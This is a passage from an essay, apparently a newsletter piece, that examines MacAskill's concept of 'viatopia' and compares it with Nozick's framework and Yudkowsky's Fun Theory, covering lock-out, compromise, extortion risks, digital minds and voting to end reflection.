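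MacAskill rejects utopianism, by which he means choosing an ideal society and heading straight for it. People in every generation have been confident they knew what a perfect society looked like, and their descendants have found the mistakes obvious. He also rejects the opposite approach of solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism". MacAskill sees much in its favour, but he expects superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once, which people will need some way to rank. They may have to choose, for example, between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to become wiser and safer first.

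In *Better Futures* he gave four plausible conditions for viatopia:

- Existential risk, the risk of extinction or some other permanent catastrophe, is very low.
- Many different moral points of view can flourish.
- Many possible futures remain open.
- People make major decisions through thoughtful, reflective processes.

The 2026 essay adds goods that would help a society whatever its aims, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war. MacAskill models these on the all-purpose goods in Rawls's thin theory of the good. He also wants better arguments to win out over time, and he wants the institutions that make this possible to be hard to overturn.

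MacAskill regards Nozick's framework as one possible viatopia. But a world of free communities that never questioned anything would satisfy Nozick, while it would probably fail MacAskill's test because it wouldn't be on its way to anything better.

### The constitutional convention

In an interview published in April 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Rob Wiblin compared viatopia to a constitutional convention. People founding a country may disagree about its laws but still agree on how to debate and vote on them. MacAskill liked the analogy. The few dozen men who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 could have given permanent power to one family, but they chose procedures that left room for debate and change.

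MacAskill uses the term "lock-out" for deliberately fixing an open-ended process in place. One of his examples is a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. The first settlers might take resources that nobody could recover later, so waiting would leave the decision to people who may understand it better.

But women and enslaved people had no seat at the American constitutional convention. The Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 to the clause that protected the import of slaves, and Americans abolished slavery only after a civil war. A procedure can allow change on most subjects and still protect a terrible wrong, especially when the victims have no part in it. Digital minds could be in that position if people decide who has a vote before they understand which minds have interests.

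### Objections to viatopia

Wiblin also asked whether the idea was "slightly vacuous", since nobody objects to being on the way to a good future. MacAskill replied that he meant it as a framework for organising people's thinking, but that it does rule out some approaches. A utopian might give a superintelligent AI one moral theory and control of the world. Someone who solves problems one at a time might race to build AI that prevents disease and death. MacAskill would resist both, because avoiding a bad and irreversible future matters more to him than getting the benefits early.

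His reply is stronger against the utopian than against the piecemeal reformer. As Wiblin pointed out, a piecemeal reformer can also treat extinction as an urgent problem, and most reformers already want peace, wealth and knowledge. The practical difference is that MacAskill would give up more near-term benefits to keep options open, and the people who would have received those benefits may die waiting.

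A reader of the newsletter version objected to the word "we". The reader argued that most people are unwilling or unable to discuss where society should go, and that those who try can't agree, so expecting a useful consensus is itself utopian. MacAskill's remarks in the interview partly answer this, because he doesn't count on consensus. He thinks many people won't reflect at all, and that others will reflect carefully but from bad starting points. Some might even alter their own minds so that they never consider a rival view.

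MacAskill puts more hope in compromise. People who care mostly about Earth could look after it, while people who want as many happy lives as possible could settle distant stars, and both groups could get nearly everything they want. But this fails if two groups both want the stars and each thinks the other's idea of happiness is almost worthless. Compromise also invites extortion, since someone could threaten to build the cruellest farm they could unless others gave them what they wanted. He calls this his biggest worry about the approach. People would need to agree on some rules against threats before they could trade safely, so the reader's objection still has force.

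Compromise also requires that many people hold power. Some people who worry about extinction would prefer that only a few hold it, because each additional group able to build a dangerous AI or biological weapon adds to the risk. MacAskill disagrees, partly because a single ruler would probably have mistaken values and hear little criticism. Even so, his conditions can conflict, and protecting moral diversity might require accepting more existential risk.

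Another reader asked whether a safe superintelligence would answer these questions much better than humans. It might, and consulting one would be compatible with viatopia. Letting it make the whole decision would be closer to CEV, and someone would still have to decide whose values it started from and what to do if people rejected its conclusions.

### The same societies under different conditions

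Conditions on lives and conditions on decisions can give opposite verdicts on the same society.

| Society | Fun Theory | Nozick's framework | Viatopia's conditions on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After long reflection, everyone freely chooses a drug that gives permanent bliss | Fails | Passes | Passes until people take the drug |
| Life is varied and challenging, but nobody can change the rules or leave | Mostly passes | Fails | Fails |
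| People live in free communities that never question anything | Fails | Passes | Probably fails |

In the second society, people face hard problems, learn new things and grow stronger. They plan their own lives under stable rules, as Yudkowsky wanted. His law about having a real say in a small group's politics counts against this society, but most of his other laws don't. Suppose the founders believed that digital minds feel nothing, and wrote into the rules that owners may do what they like with them. Two centuries later, scientists discover that these minds suffer. The inhabitants may be horrified, but they can't do anything about it. Someone who judged this society only by the conditions on lives would largely miss this fault, which violates the conditions on decisions.

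The blissful society is a harder case. Its people weighed every argument, forced nobody and chose unanimously. If only 99 per cent had agreed, Nozick would have let the rest live elsewhere. Conditions on how people decide therefore give no reason to object before they take the drug, even though they may lose nearly everything of value by taking it. MacAskill's exact definition doesn't settle the case, because whether this society was on track for a near-best future depends on how good permanent bliss is. A fair and thoughtful procedure makes a good outcome more likely, but people can follow it and still choose badly.

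### Voting to end reflection

Conditions on how a society makes decisions raise the same dilemma as Fun Theory when the society votes to stop reflecting. Either the vote is binding and the conditions last only as long as people want them, or it isn't and people today have imposed a permanent rule on everyone after them.

Nozick asks whether some parts of his own framework would have to be fixed permanently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he wrote in 2001 that a society should use force only to uphold an "ethics of respect", a set of rights against interference. A society that voted to drop even this short list of rights would still face the dilemma.

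MacAskill asks only that a viatopia's institutions should not be "easily overturned". This would let a society vote to end reflection but make such a vote hard to win. Suppose a society votes on the question every 50 years, and each vote has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly favouring an end to reflection. If one vote is enough, the society will almost certainly make the mistake within 10,000 years, because it holds 200 votes and can't undo the result. If ending reflection takes three votes in a row, the chance falls to about 16 per cent. Requiring three votes protects later generations without permanently taking the choice away from them, but it wouldn't help much if the same propaganda influenced all three.

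A reader of the newsletter version suggested going further, with a society that never gives a final answer about how to live and stays open to a better one, but wasn't sure the idea was coherent. It could mean that people always keep the ability to reconsider. It can't mean that they keep every option open, because choosing one future usually closes off others.

If the people of the blissful society came off the drug for one day every hundred years to decide again, they would give up less than 0.003 per cent of their bliss. Someone who believes in permanent bliss could accept that small loss as a precaution against being wrong, whereas a requirement of constant novelty would forbid permanent bliss altogether.

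But the day off the drug must give people a real chance to choose differently. If they woke still wanting nothing, they would always vote to go back, and the vote would mean no more than the consent of Nozick's willing slaves. They would have to be capable of dissatisfaction, know about other ways to live, and be able to learn something that might change their minds, so their lives would have to meet some of Yudkowsky's conditions for at least that day.
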